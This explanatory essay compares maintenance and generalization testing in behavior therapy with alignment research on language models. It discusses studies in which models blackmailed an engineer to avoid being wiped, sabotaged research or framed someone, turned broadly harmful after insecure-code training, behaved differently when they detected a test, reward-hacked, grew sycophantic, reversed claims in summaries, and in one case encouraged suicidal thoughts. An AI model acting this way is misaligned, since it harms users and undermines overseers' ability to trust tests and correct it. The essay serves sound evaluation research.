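Researchers often deliver the treatment themselves and leave soon afterward. In the sample from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, the experimenter typically carried out the treatment, and the most common setting was one arranged to resemble everyday life. Researchers also delivered the treatment in seven of the 15 self-management studies. If nobody at the child's school knows how to run the test after the project ends, a researcher has to go back. Testing three children at one, three, six and twelve months, with three sessions per child each time, would take 36 visits after the main study.

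Researchers may also run out of time for follow-up. A study that begins in January may reach its last child in May, just before the school closes for the summer. By September the child may have a new teacher or attend a different school. A student may have to submit a thesis before a six-month follow-up is possible, and a grant may run out even sooner.

Researchers also have little incentive to wait. A study that has shown a clear treatment effect is ready to publish, and waiting another six months will delay it and may show that the effect has gone. The family and the field would benefit from knowing this, but the researcher bears most of the burden of finding out.

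In some cases treatment shouldn't stop. A man who has just stopped hitting his head may need continued treatment to stay safe. Wauters and colleagues raise a related concern about people with progressive aphasia. Putting them in an untreated control group, even briefly, may deny them help while they can still benefit from it. Some of the aphasia studies let people keep their practice materials or gave them extra sessions before the maintenance test. That was probably good for the patients, but it obscures how long the effects of the original therapy lasted.

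Follow-ups are also harder to interpret for people with progressive aphasia, because they will lose words over time with or without therapy. If the number of trained pictures someone can name falls from 20 in March to 15 in September, but the number of similar untrained pictures falls from 20 to 8, the therapy may have slowed the loss of the trained words. A follow-up that tested only the trained pictures would miss this benefit. Wauters and colleagues therefore counted stable performance as a success when performance in a comparison condition declined.

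Programs that do more to help a skill last can take more work to run. Arredulfo and colleagues recommend teaching classmates or siblings to respond when a child shares, because other children often don't react with thanks or praise. This takes extra time because the researcher has to teach the classmates as well as the child. To reward every new form of sharing, somebody would have to watch the child for much of the day.

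There is no established standard for how long after treatment to test maintenance, so researchers can easily choose a short interval. Arredulfo and colleagues found tests that ranged from one week to several months after treatment. They consider one week unlikely to capture long-term effects and recommend several tests over an extended period. Until journals or funders ask for this, a researcher who tests once after a week can still report that the study assessed maintenance.

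Researchers who attempt a long follow-up also lose some families, who can't be found or no longer want to take part. This can bias the result as well as shrink the sample. Suppose ten children learn to share, and five still share a year later. Parents who are pleased with the program may be more willing to let the researcher return, so the researcher reaches four of the five children who still share and only two of the five who don't. The researcher will then find that four of six children (67%) kept the skill, when the true figure is 50%. If the article also says that four of the original ten couldn't be tested, readers can work out that the true figure is between 40% and 80%.

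## How do researchers test whether an AI model's trained disposition carries over to new situations?

AI developers face the same problem as therapists, on a larger scale. They can train a model to behave well in the situations they think of, but people will use it in many others.

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents (pretraining), then train it further on material chosen to change its behavior (fine-tuning). Alignment training is the part of this work meant to give the model dispositions such as honesty. Some of it uses written examples of good answers, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The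 situations and inputs in all this material make up the model's training distribution.

Researchers test whether a trained disposition carries over by giving the model situations outside its training distribution. Such a test is a generalization probe, and readers can evaluate it as they would a probe with a child. They need to know what the training contained, how the test differed from it, how the model scored without the training, and whether the model could distinguish the test from ordinary use.

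### Teaching a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests built on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model works with a company's emails, which show that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These are the averages:

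| Extra training | Tokens of training text | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

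The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of situations very similar to the tests. The model declined to misbehave in every transcript, but training on them removed only about a third of the misbehavior. The researchers then generated new answers with an instruction to think carefully about rules and honesty, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers explained why the model was declining, and training on them reduced misbehavior much more.

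The advice material looked far less like the tests. A user might ask for help with a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the model would reply with advice. It was the user who faced the dilemma, and the model only had to talk about it. (The report's introduction says this training cut misbehavior to zero, but a later comparison implies about 1%.)

In Kutasov and colleagues' three tests, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like material. Their automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehavior, showed a difference. Training on the test-like material did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of the audit.

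Training a model on situations like a test also makes the test less useful, because a low blackmail rate may then show only that developers trained the model not to blackmail, rather than that it behaves well more generally. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. But Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

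### Why did the advice work better?

One explanation is that advice teaches general principles, while test-like situations teach the model what to do in those situations. But the quality of the answers also mattered a great deal, and advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself. The researchers had produced the advice in several steps, and in the last step a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of Claude's values. When they left out this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. To compare the two kinds of situation fairly, the researchers would need to put the answers to the test-like situations through the same rewriting.

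The researchers also tried many versions of their training material. If someone tries twenty versions and picks the one with the lowest score on three tests, part of that version's success on those tests will be luck. This is less of a problem for the audits if the researchers did not use them to choose a version.

*Teaching Claude Why* is evidence that alignment training can carry over to quite different situations, but not that it usually does. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if *Teaching Claude Why* describes the most successful methods and Lindsey describes the usual result.

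A model's success on its training examples also doesn't show how it will behave in other situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models that received identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A researcher who looked only at the examples would have had no reason to expect this difference. Similarly, two children can have identical training records even though one is following the therapist's words and the other a hand movement.

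*Teaching Claude Why* reports a cue of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a version of the research sabotage test, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the name was not Claude. Part of its good behavior evidently depended on the name, much as the children's behavior in Rincover and Koegel's 1975 study depended on something in the treatment room. This matters outside the laboratory because a business that builds a product on Claude can call it something else.

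A related gap appeared in the models' answers about their values. After training on documents about the constitution, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap was still there in Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues note that Sonnet 4 had not read about the test scenarios, because its pretraining ended before Anthropic published them. It may still have recognized that it was being tested, since an inbox that contains both a plan to delete the model and the means of stopping that plan is rather contrived. The researchers suspect that the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would. Consistent with this, training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In one comparison, training on such stories together with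 a large set of documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If their explanation is right, the tests partly measure how the model continues a piece of fiction.

### How far is a test from the training?

Kutasov and colleagues call the advice material very different from the tests, but they don't say how different. The generalization map has the same limitation.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the difference. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material makes a model misbehave more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. This generalization is unwanted, but researchers can measure how far it spreads in the same way.

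When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Prompts that the model treats as similar tend to have similar lists. Li and colleagues averaged the lists for all the training prompts to get a central point *c*. For a test prompt with the list *x*, they defined the distance as

distance = 1 − (*x* · *c*) / (|*x*| |*c*|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so a prompt that points the same way as *c* has a distance of 0 and a prompt at a right angle to *c* has a distance of 1. If each list had only two numbers and *c* was (1, 0), a prompt at (0.8, 0.6) would be 0.2 away and a prompt at (0, 1) would be 1 away.

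They measured these distances before the harmful training, for 822 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot website. After the training, another AI model rated each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). Across 12 combinations of model and training material, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. It was −0.07 in the same models before the harmful training, so the prompts alone did not explain the pattern.

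This is a strong result, and it is useful because researchers can calculate the distance before training. But two choices make the result look stronger. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the best correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. They also averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, so distance is probably a poorer guide to any single prompt. In addition, for three of the four kinds of training material, the nearer prompts tended to be more open-ended. A request for a poem gives a model more room to be evil than a request for a translation, so the correlation may partly reflect how open-ended the prompts were. That explanation works less well for insecure code, where the researchers found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

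The AI rater was only moderately reliable. Its scores on 200 answers had a rank correlation of 0.60 with a person's. Random rating errors would usually make the link with distance look weaker than it is, so the rater's reliability is less of a worry than the choice of layer.

Li and colleagues also compared the trained models with models that had received no harmful training but had been told in the prompt to be evil. They concluded that the prompted models showed no trend with distance. The average supports this, but the individual models vary widely:

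| Correlation of evilness with distance | After training on insecure code | Told to be evil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 |

Telling Olmo to be evil produced the same pattern as training it. Prompts near the training material may make any evil version of Olmo answer more harmfully, in which case generalization from the training can't explain all of the correlation.

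The distance measure failed when the researchers changed a question's form but kept its meaning. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions, in 200 different ways. In four trained models, the evilness scores for the same question then varied by 51 to 74 points on average, and the distance barely helped predict which additions would make the answers worse. With random tokens and paraphrases together, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.07.

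A weighted combination of the activations did better, with weights chosen to match the trained models' evilness scores on the chatbot prompts. It correlated at 0.33 to 0.75 with the effects of rewording. But it requires a model that has already had the harmful training, so it can't provide the early warning that makes the distance attractive.

The form of the training material also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same harmful content as either advice or computer code. Models trained on the code versions misbehaved about half as much on the test questions, which were ordinary chat questions. This fits the general finding, because advice looks more like chat than code does. Testing the code-trained models on questions about code could show whether they had learned less misbehavior or had learned it mainly for code.

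The effects of harmless training can spread in a similar way. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model to reproduce the range of answers that Americans give in opinion polls. Training reduced the average mismatch between the model and the public from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and to 0.13 on new ones, so nearly all the improvement carried over. Carry-over to other topics depended on how closely they were related, as politics is to trust in institutions. Training on answers from a quiz show also reduced the model's creative ability, which researchers would not have found by testing it only on surveys and quizzes.

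These results seem to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on material that looked unlike the tests worked best. But material that looks different to a person may be close in a model's activations. Calculating the distance between the advice material and the blackmail test would show whether it was. Li and colleagues also studied only harmful training, and harmful habits may fade with distance more than ethical reasoning does.

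### When the training carries over too far

A child who waves at every passerby at the far end of the hall has generalized too much. Horner and colleagues recommended testing for this by including situations where the person should not respond, and the same advice applies to AI models. For example, a model that has learned not to spread false claims should still be able to report accurately what others have claimed.

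In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents in 940 matched pairs. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. A good summary reports either claim as written. Every aligned model they tested did so less often when the claim contradicted its beliefs, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. This matching means the length or style of the writing can't explain the difference.

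They also tested some models at several points in training. For a large model, Tulu-3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after training on example answers. It grew to 31.2 points after the next stage, which used pairs of answers with one marked as better. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without indicating the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A hospital that used such a model to summarize patients' notes might never notice the reversals, because the summaries would read well.

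Most of the increase came in the second stage, but the comparison between stages doesn't show which material caused it. The gap still reached about 20 points in a separate training run without the safety material, so learning to avoid unsafe content doesn't fully explain the increase. The model may also have learned more generally to prefer claims it treats as true.

One weakness of the probes was that they presented each false claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, which would be odd in a real document. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarizing, it often treated such documents as fiction, satire or a thought experiment, including 57.5% of those that contradicted its beliefs on safety topics. It might have summarized a sincere document with the same mistake differently.

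### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Job coaches and nurses behaved better when they could see an observer. Similarly, a language model may recognize from the wording of a prompt that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves outside tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

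Researchers looked for signs of awareness of being tested in six models whose activations they could inspect. They took 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the differences in activations to get a direction from "test" to "real use", then checked where other prompts fell along it.

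At the best layer of each model, a real user's message fell nearer the "real use" end of the direction than a question from an honesty test more than 70% of the time. This statistic is the same as the nonoverlap of all pairs, so 50% would be chance. A random direction did not separate the prompts. But the direction may have picked up a difference in topic, length or style between people's messages and test questions. A better check would compare test questions with real messages on the same topics and in the same style.

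Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from the honesty test, and had another AI model look for hints that the model had detected it was being tested. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The answers with hints were also not reliably the ones whose prompts looked most test-like in the activations. So a researcher can't conclude that a model didn't detect a test just because its answers don't mention one. Lindsey reports that the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading answers may become even less informative.

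Rincover and Koegel identified their cues by adding and removing them, and researchers can do something similar inside a model. Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations of four of the models toward the "test" end as the models wrote. This increased signs of awareness by up to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for one Olmo model and about 0.2 for a larger one. Shifting toward "real use" did not consistently reduce these signs, because there were hardly any to begin with.

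This shows that the direction can affect what a model writes about being tested, but not whether the model becomes less honest when it no longer detects a test, which is the more important question. The models were answering questions from an honesty test, so scoring those responses for honesty would have helped answer this. Researchers would also need to compare the result with an equally strong shift in a random direction, because strong shifts can damage a model in general, and one of the models sometimes returned empty answers.

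### Why testing the untrained model may not be enough

Training can change both how a model behaves and how well it detects tests. Heidari and colleagues followed two Olmo models through their training. The models' activations already separated tests from real use after pretraining, and did so better after the first stage of fine-tuning. The share of answers with some sign of test awareness also rose, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one.

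*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models became better at detecting signs of a test after researchers fine-tuned them to be more sycophantic, or readier to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Alignment training that rewards answers people like could conceivably have the same effect by accident.

Suppose developers train a model not to deceive people and then test it both before and after. In this invented example, we also know how often it deceives people in ordinary use:

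| | In the test | In ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 22% | 24% |
| After training | 2% | 20% |

The comparison with the untrained model correctly shows that training reduced deception in the test by 20 points, but the reduction in ordinary use was only 4 points. The model has mostly learned to be honest in situations that look like tests, and the developers cannot know this because they see only the test column.

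### What thousands of probes can't fix

In other respects these tests are much better than those in most single-case studies. AI researchers can save a copy of the model from before training and give both versions the same questions on the same day. A therapist has to measure a child's baseline before training begins, and something besides the training may change in the meantime. Testing also doesn't change the model if researchers start each conversation afresh and don't train it on the results, so they can run a thousand probes without causing practice effects or extinction.

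Researchers can detect small effects by using many probes. In the study of summaries, the smallest gap was 3.8 points, but with 940 pairs of documents, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Ten approaches to a child would be too few to detect a gap that small.

Running many tests can put a low upper bound on a model's rate of misbehavior, but only for situations like those tested. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%. But if every test contains the same clue that it is a test, such as an unlikely coincidence in somebody's inbox, the model's behavior without that clue is still unknown, and another 3,000 tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

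AI researchers are especially prone to this problem because they often have a model write the scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of test-like situations for training, in all of which the AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Probes written this way can look varied because the companies and characters differ, even when the plot is the same.

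Researchers can vary a cue they suspect. For example, they could run half the probes under a name other than Claude, or ask each question in several wordings, since a few random tokens were enough to change the answers of Li and colleagues' models. Unsuspected cues are harder to deal with, but tests that different people built in different ways are less likely to share one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, while trying to improve scores on certain benchmarks. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits that lasted several turns of conversation, which is good evidence that the improvements did not depend on the details of the original benchmarks. The methods also worked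 on models up to 4.7 times larger. Like repeating a treatment with another child, this is evidence about how general the finding is, not about whether one model's behavior carries over to new situations.

Although these tests differ, they are all tests rather than real use. Monitoring a model in real use is the closest equivalent to covertly observing nurses at work. Lindsey's team is working on ways to do this by reading the model's activations, so that researchers don't have to rely on what it writes.

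## What would count as maintenance in an AI model?

A child who learned to wave in March may have stopped by June, but a language model doesn't forget as the weeks pass. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the text it receives. If nobody changes either, it will answer a question in June as it would have in March, apart from some randomness in its choice of words. Repeated probes also give it no practice, as long as each is run separately.

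The usual definition of maintenance is too easy for a model to meet. Developers normally stop training a model before they release it, so almost every test of a released model is a follow-up with all the training removed, and waiting another six months adds nothing. If a researcher tests a company's chatbot in March and June and gets clearly different results, the company has probably changed something.

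A more useful question is whether a disposition survives the events that can change a model's behavior:

- Somebody trains the model further.
- A conversation becomes very long.
- A business gives the model a new system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) or new tools, such as access to email.
- The developer replaces the model with a new version.

A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, so researchers should run and report them separately.

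### Does the disposition survive further training?

Developers train models in stages, so a disposition from an early stage has to survive the later ones. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies dispositions that come from midtraining, in which a model is trained on extra documents after pretraining and before it learns to follow instructions.

One experiment used an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of fairness rules that never mentions cost. Another copy was trained on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then had the same instruction training and were trained on 8,192 examples of the task, in which following the charter and maximizing profit always led to the same choice of crew.

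When the researchers tested cases in which the two motives favored different crews, each copy's choices usually matched the motive described in its earlier documents. The copies had identical later training, so those documents must have caused the difference, and their effect had lasted through that training.

The researchers then repeated the last stage with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor the opposite motive:

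| Motive in the documents | Choices that followed it after neutral examples | After 2% conflicting examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

Surprisingly, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens, but they were the only examples that distinguished the two motives. Hiring the cheapest crew fitted all 8,192 of the charter-trained copy's examples, while following the charter fitted only 8,028. The result suggests that extensive early training gives little protection against a few later examples that bear directly on the same choice. It doesn't mean that any 2% of bad data will erase any disposition.

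The charter-trained copy that had switched to profit still recited the charter and claimed to prefer following rules over profit about as often as the copy that hadn't switched. A researcher who measured persistence by asking the model about its values would have found almost no change.

Later training can also weaken a disposition without contradicting it. In another experiment with a Gemma model, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of neutral task. The charter documents gave the model a 34% lead over a comparison model in following the charter after worked examples, but only an 8% lead after reinforcement learning. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter but still hired the cheapest crew. Most conditions had only one training run and the setting is artificial, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

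Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose a value that ordinary training rarely touches. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 documents that linked concern for animals with good results. A second copy learned from questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then had ordinary instruction training that had nothing to do with animals. These are their scores on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, which another AI model graded:

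| | Before ordinary training | After 2,500 examples | After 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Trained on questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Difference in points | 36.4 | 6.2 | 0.5 |

According to the paper's list of contributions, the gains survive later fine-tuning, but according to its abstract, the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples. The table supports the abstract. The document-trained copy lost 29 points during the first 2,500 examples. It lost nothing more after that, but the other copy gained 10 points and caught up.

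Ordinary training can evidently raise scores on this test, perhaps because it makes a model better at answering questions in general. Some or all of the final 52.2% may therefore not be due to the documents. Measuring how much would require a third copy with only the ordinary training. Cone wanted baselines for Walker and Buckley's pupils for the same reason. Another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments did have a suitable control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on documents about animals showed more compassion toward people than this control, both before and after instruction training.

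In a related experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that training on example answers greatly reduced compassion scores, but reinforcement learning did not. Baines and colleagues appeared to find the opposite, but they used reinforcement learning on the task in which the two motives competed, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh used it to reward generally helpful answers. The content of the later training may matter more than the method.

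Results from larger experiments are also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios about well-behaved AIs. A second copy was trained on scenarios about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason using mathematics and coding problems. The effects of the scenarios tended to fade during this training. Afterward, the first two copies showed no consistent difference in realistic chats, and all three behaved about equally well on average when acting as agents. However, Baines and colleagues note that the benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

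Later training can strengthen a disposition too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave 108 models deliberate faults and then trained them to be more consistent, mostly using their own answers as examples. Two of the seven methods reduced reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) in 80% of runs, but every method made sycophancy worse more often than better. Africa and Mani suggest that this kind of training reinforces stable habits and weakens erratic ones. Developers who use it to make a model more reliable could unintentionally make it more sycophantic.

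Researchers can also try to remove a disposition on purpose, much as Wacker and colleagues challenged children's new behavior during treatment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and caution. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a copy from before the reinforcement learning. Scores on these tests normally run from 0 to 1, and both models got worse:

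| Test | Fall without the reinforcement learning | Fall with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training damaged the health advice almost equally in both models, but the damage spread much less to other behavior in the model that had learned the beneficial traits. This is a useful kind of persistence, but the experiment doesn't show that rewarding those traits caused it. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same effect.

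### Does it survive a long conversation?

A model reads the whole conversation, or as much as fits, each time it replies, so its behavior can change between the first reply and the thousandth even though its weights stay the same.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured this in long coding sessions. Their main example was a session with 1,242 user turns, which they copied at 12 points. They asked each copy unrelated questions, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded it. The original session never contained the questions, so earlier probes couldn't affect later ones, which a researcher can't guarantee with a child.

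In a new chat, a model would typically say it had no preferences. After the coding session, it might choose Python and explain why. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after meaningless text of the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference.

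The change was usually present at the first point the researchers measured, rather than building up gradually, so it doesn't resemble a skill that slowly fades. If they had tested only at the thousandth turn, the change would have looked like the result of a very long conversation.

The size of the change is uncertain. Across 57 sessions, the average gap for one model was only 0.165 points on the main judge's scores, and essentially zero when two judges' scores were combined. In the 23-model comparison, every model continued the same transcript of a session with Claude, so most of them were continuing another model's words. Finally, naming a favorite language is a change in a model's manner, which is very different from becoming dishonest.

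Ding and colleagues restored the model's usual manner by inserting one short exchange. But the exchange described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the right answer to a question about preferences. The result is good evidence that the change is easy to reverse, but it only weakly supports the idea that the original disposition came back by itself.

More serious changes can happen in other kinds of conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked three models' activations along a direction that separates the usual assistant from other characters. Coding kept the models close to the assistant end, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.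 Coding seemed harmless in this study but not in Ding and colleagues', possibly because Lu and colleagues measured the models as they coded, while Ding and colleagues interrupted them to ask personal questions.

A long conversation can also bring a trained disposition back as a prompt loses its influence. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) examined models told to play a particular character. As the dialogues continued, the models played the character less faithfully, and their personality scores moved toward those of the same models without a character.

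### Are some of these really tests of generalization?

A new system prompt or a long conversation changes what the model reads but not its weights. One could reasonably object that the model hasn't had to maintain anything and researchers are testing the same disposition in a new situation. That would be generalization by Stokes and Baer's definition.

The objection is right about new prompts and tools. A researcher who gives an honest model access to email and checks whether it stays honest is running a transfer test, like those in the previous section. That test is still worth running separately, because good behavior in chat may not carry over to tool use. Baines and colleagues cite a deliberately misaligned model that took destructive actions to earn rewards but looked normal in chat tests.

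Long conversations are harder to classify. They also don't change the model's weights, but its behavior can change as the conversation goes on, so a user who got good advice in the morning may get bad advice in the same conversation that afternoon. Researchers need several measurements to see when this happens, as in a follow-up study. It seems best to call behavior that lasts through a conversation "persistence within a conversation" and to keep "maintenance" for dispositions that survive further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues use "persistence" more broadly, for resistance to both harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning.

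The distinction affects how developers fix the problem. If a model becomes dishonest after further training, they may have to retrain it or go back to an earlier copy. If it becomes dishonest only under one system prompt, they can change the prompt. If it becomes dishonest only during a long conversation, the user may just need to start a new one.

Developers can test a new version of a model for maintenance if they made it by training the old model further. If they trained it from scratch, no disposition has persisted, and they can test only whether they produced the same disposition again, which is closer to repeating a treatment with another child. Ding and colleagues found almost no change in manner after the long coding session for Claude Opus 4.1, but a change of 1.20 points for Opus 5 in a later extension of the study. The two figures may not come from the same sessions, but the difference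 is too large to assume that a new version will behave like the old one.

### Training a model one way and then back

The nearest equivalent of a reversal design for a trained disposition is to train the model in the opposite direction. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*.

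The researchers trained some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both kinds of training made the models more harmful in general. They then trained the same copies on correct answers or secure code.

They measured the results in two ways. For the first, the models rated themselves on six traits, such as whether they were honest or dishonest, with 0 for fully aligned and 1 for fully misaligned. The researchers asked in several formats. In one, they told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and noted which language it used. For the second measure, an AI judge rated the models' answers to provocative requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). The last column below gives the share of the original change that the second training undid:

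| | Before | After the first training | After the second training | Share undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated misalignment, all models | 0.043 | 0.525 | 0.187 | 70% |
| Judged harmfulness, all models | 1.30 | 3.21 | 2.35 | 45% |
| Judged harmfulness, largest trivia model | 1.29 | 4.20 | 1.72 | 85% |
| Judged harmfulness, smallest trivia model | 1.27 | 3.93 | 3.38 | 21% |

The drop from 0.525 to 0.187 is a change in what the models reported about themselves, and their answers improved less. The gap is clearest in the smallest trivia model, whose self-rating rose from 0.09 to 0.65 and then fell to 0.14, reversing about 91% of the rise. Its judged harmfulness returned only about a fifth of the way. Developers who relied on its self-rating would have thought it was nearly back to normal.

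However, the harmfulness scores may understate the recovery, because the researchers collected ten answers to each request and counted only the worst. If a model's rate of harmful answers fell from 50% to 20%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten would fall only from 99.9% to 89%.

An incomplete return to baseline also means something different for a person than for an AI model. The researchers took the vouchers away from the teenagers with diabetes and added nothing, so some of the remaining gain may have been a lasting effect.

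With the GPT-4.1 models, there was no ongoing training to withdraw, because the first training had ended before anyone measured its effects, and those effects were in the weights. The researchers instead added a second training to encourage the opposite behavior, as if a therapist had used sweets to teach a child to wave and then given the child sweets for keeping still. If the child waves less, the second training has worked, but this doesn't show that the waving had depended on the earlier sweets. If the child still waves sometimes, the second training may just have been too short.

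Two more copies of the model would make the results easier to interpret. One could receive only the second training, to show how correct answers affect a model that was never misaligned. The other could receive the first training followed by the same amount of unrelated material. If that copy's harmfulness also fell to 2.35, the drop would not be specific to training on correct answers.

Even if the model's original behavior returned completely, the first training might still have a lasting effect. To test this, researchers could count how many wrong trivia answers it takes to make the retrained model harmful again and compare this with an untouched copy, just as a therapist can count the sessions a child needs to relearn a skill. Developers who want to be sure of a full return can load the copy they saved before the first training, but its good behavior isn't evidence about the model they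 trained.

### Removing a prompt

Researchers can fully withdraw a prompt, unlike training. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested their models with and without instructions to act as a bad medical adviser. On five health and mental health tests, the instructions cut a comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model that had learned beneficial traits fell less, from 0.455 to about 0.336.

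If researchers delete such a prompt and start a new conversation, the model is exactly as it was before, because its weights never changed. They can add and remove the prompt repeatedly, which makes an almost perfect reversal design. But for the same reason, the prompt can't have a lasting effect on the model itself.

A prompt's effect can last after researchers delete the prompt if the conversation continues, because the model still reads the bad advice it has already given and may give more. To measure this, researchers could make two copies of the conversation at that point, replace the earlier bad answers with good ones in one copy, and ask the model the same new questions in both. If the model does worse in the copy with the bad answers, the effect has outlasted the prompt, though only until the user starts a new conversation.
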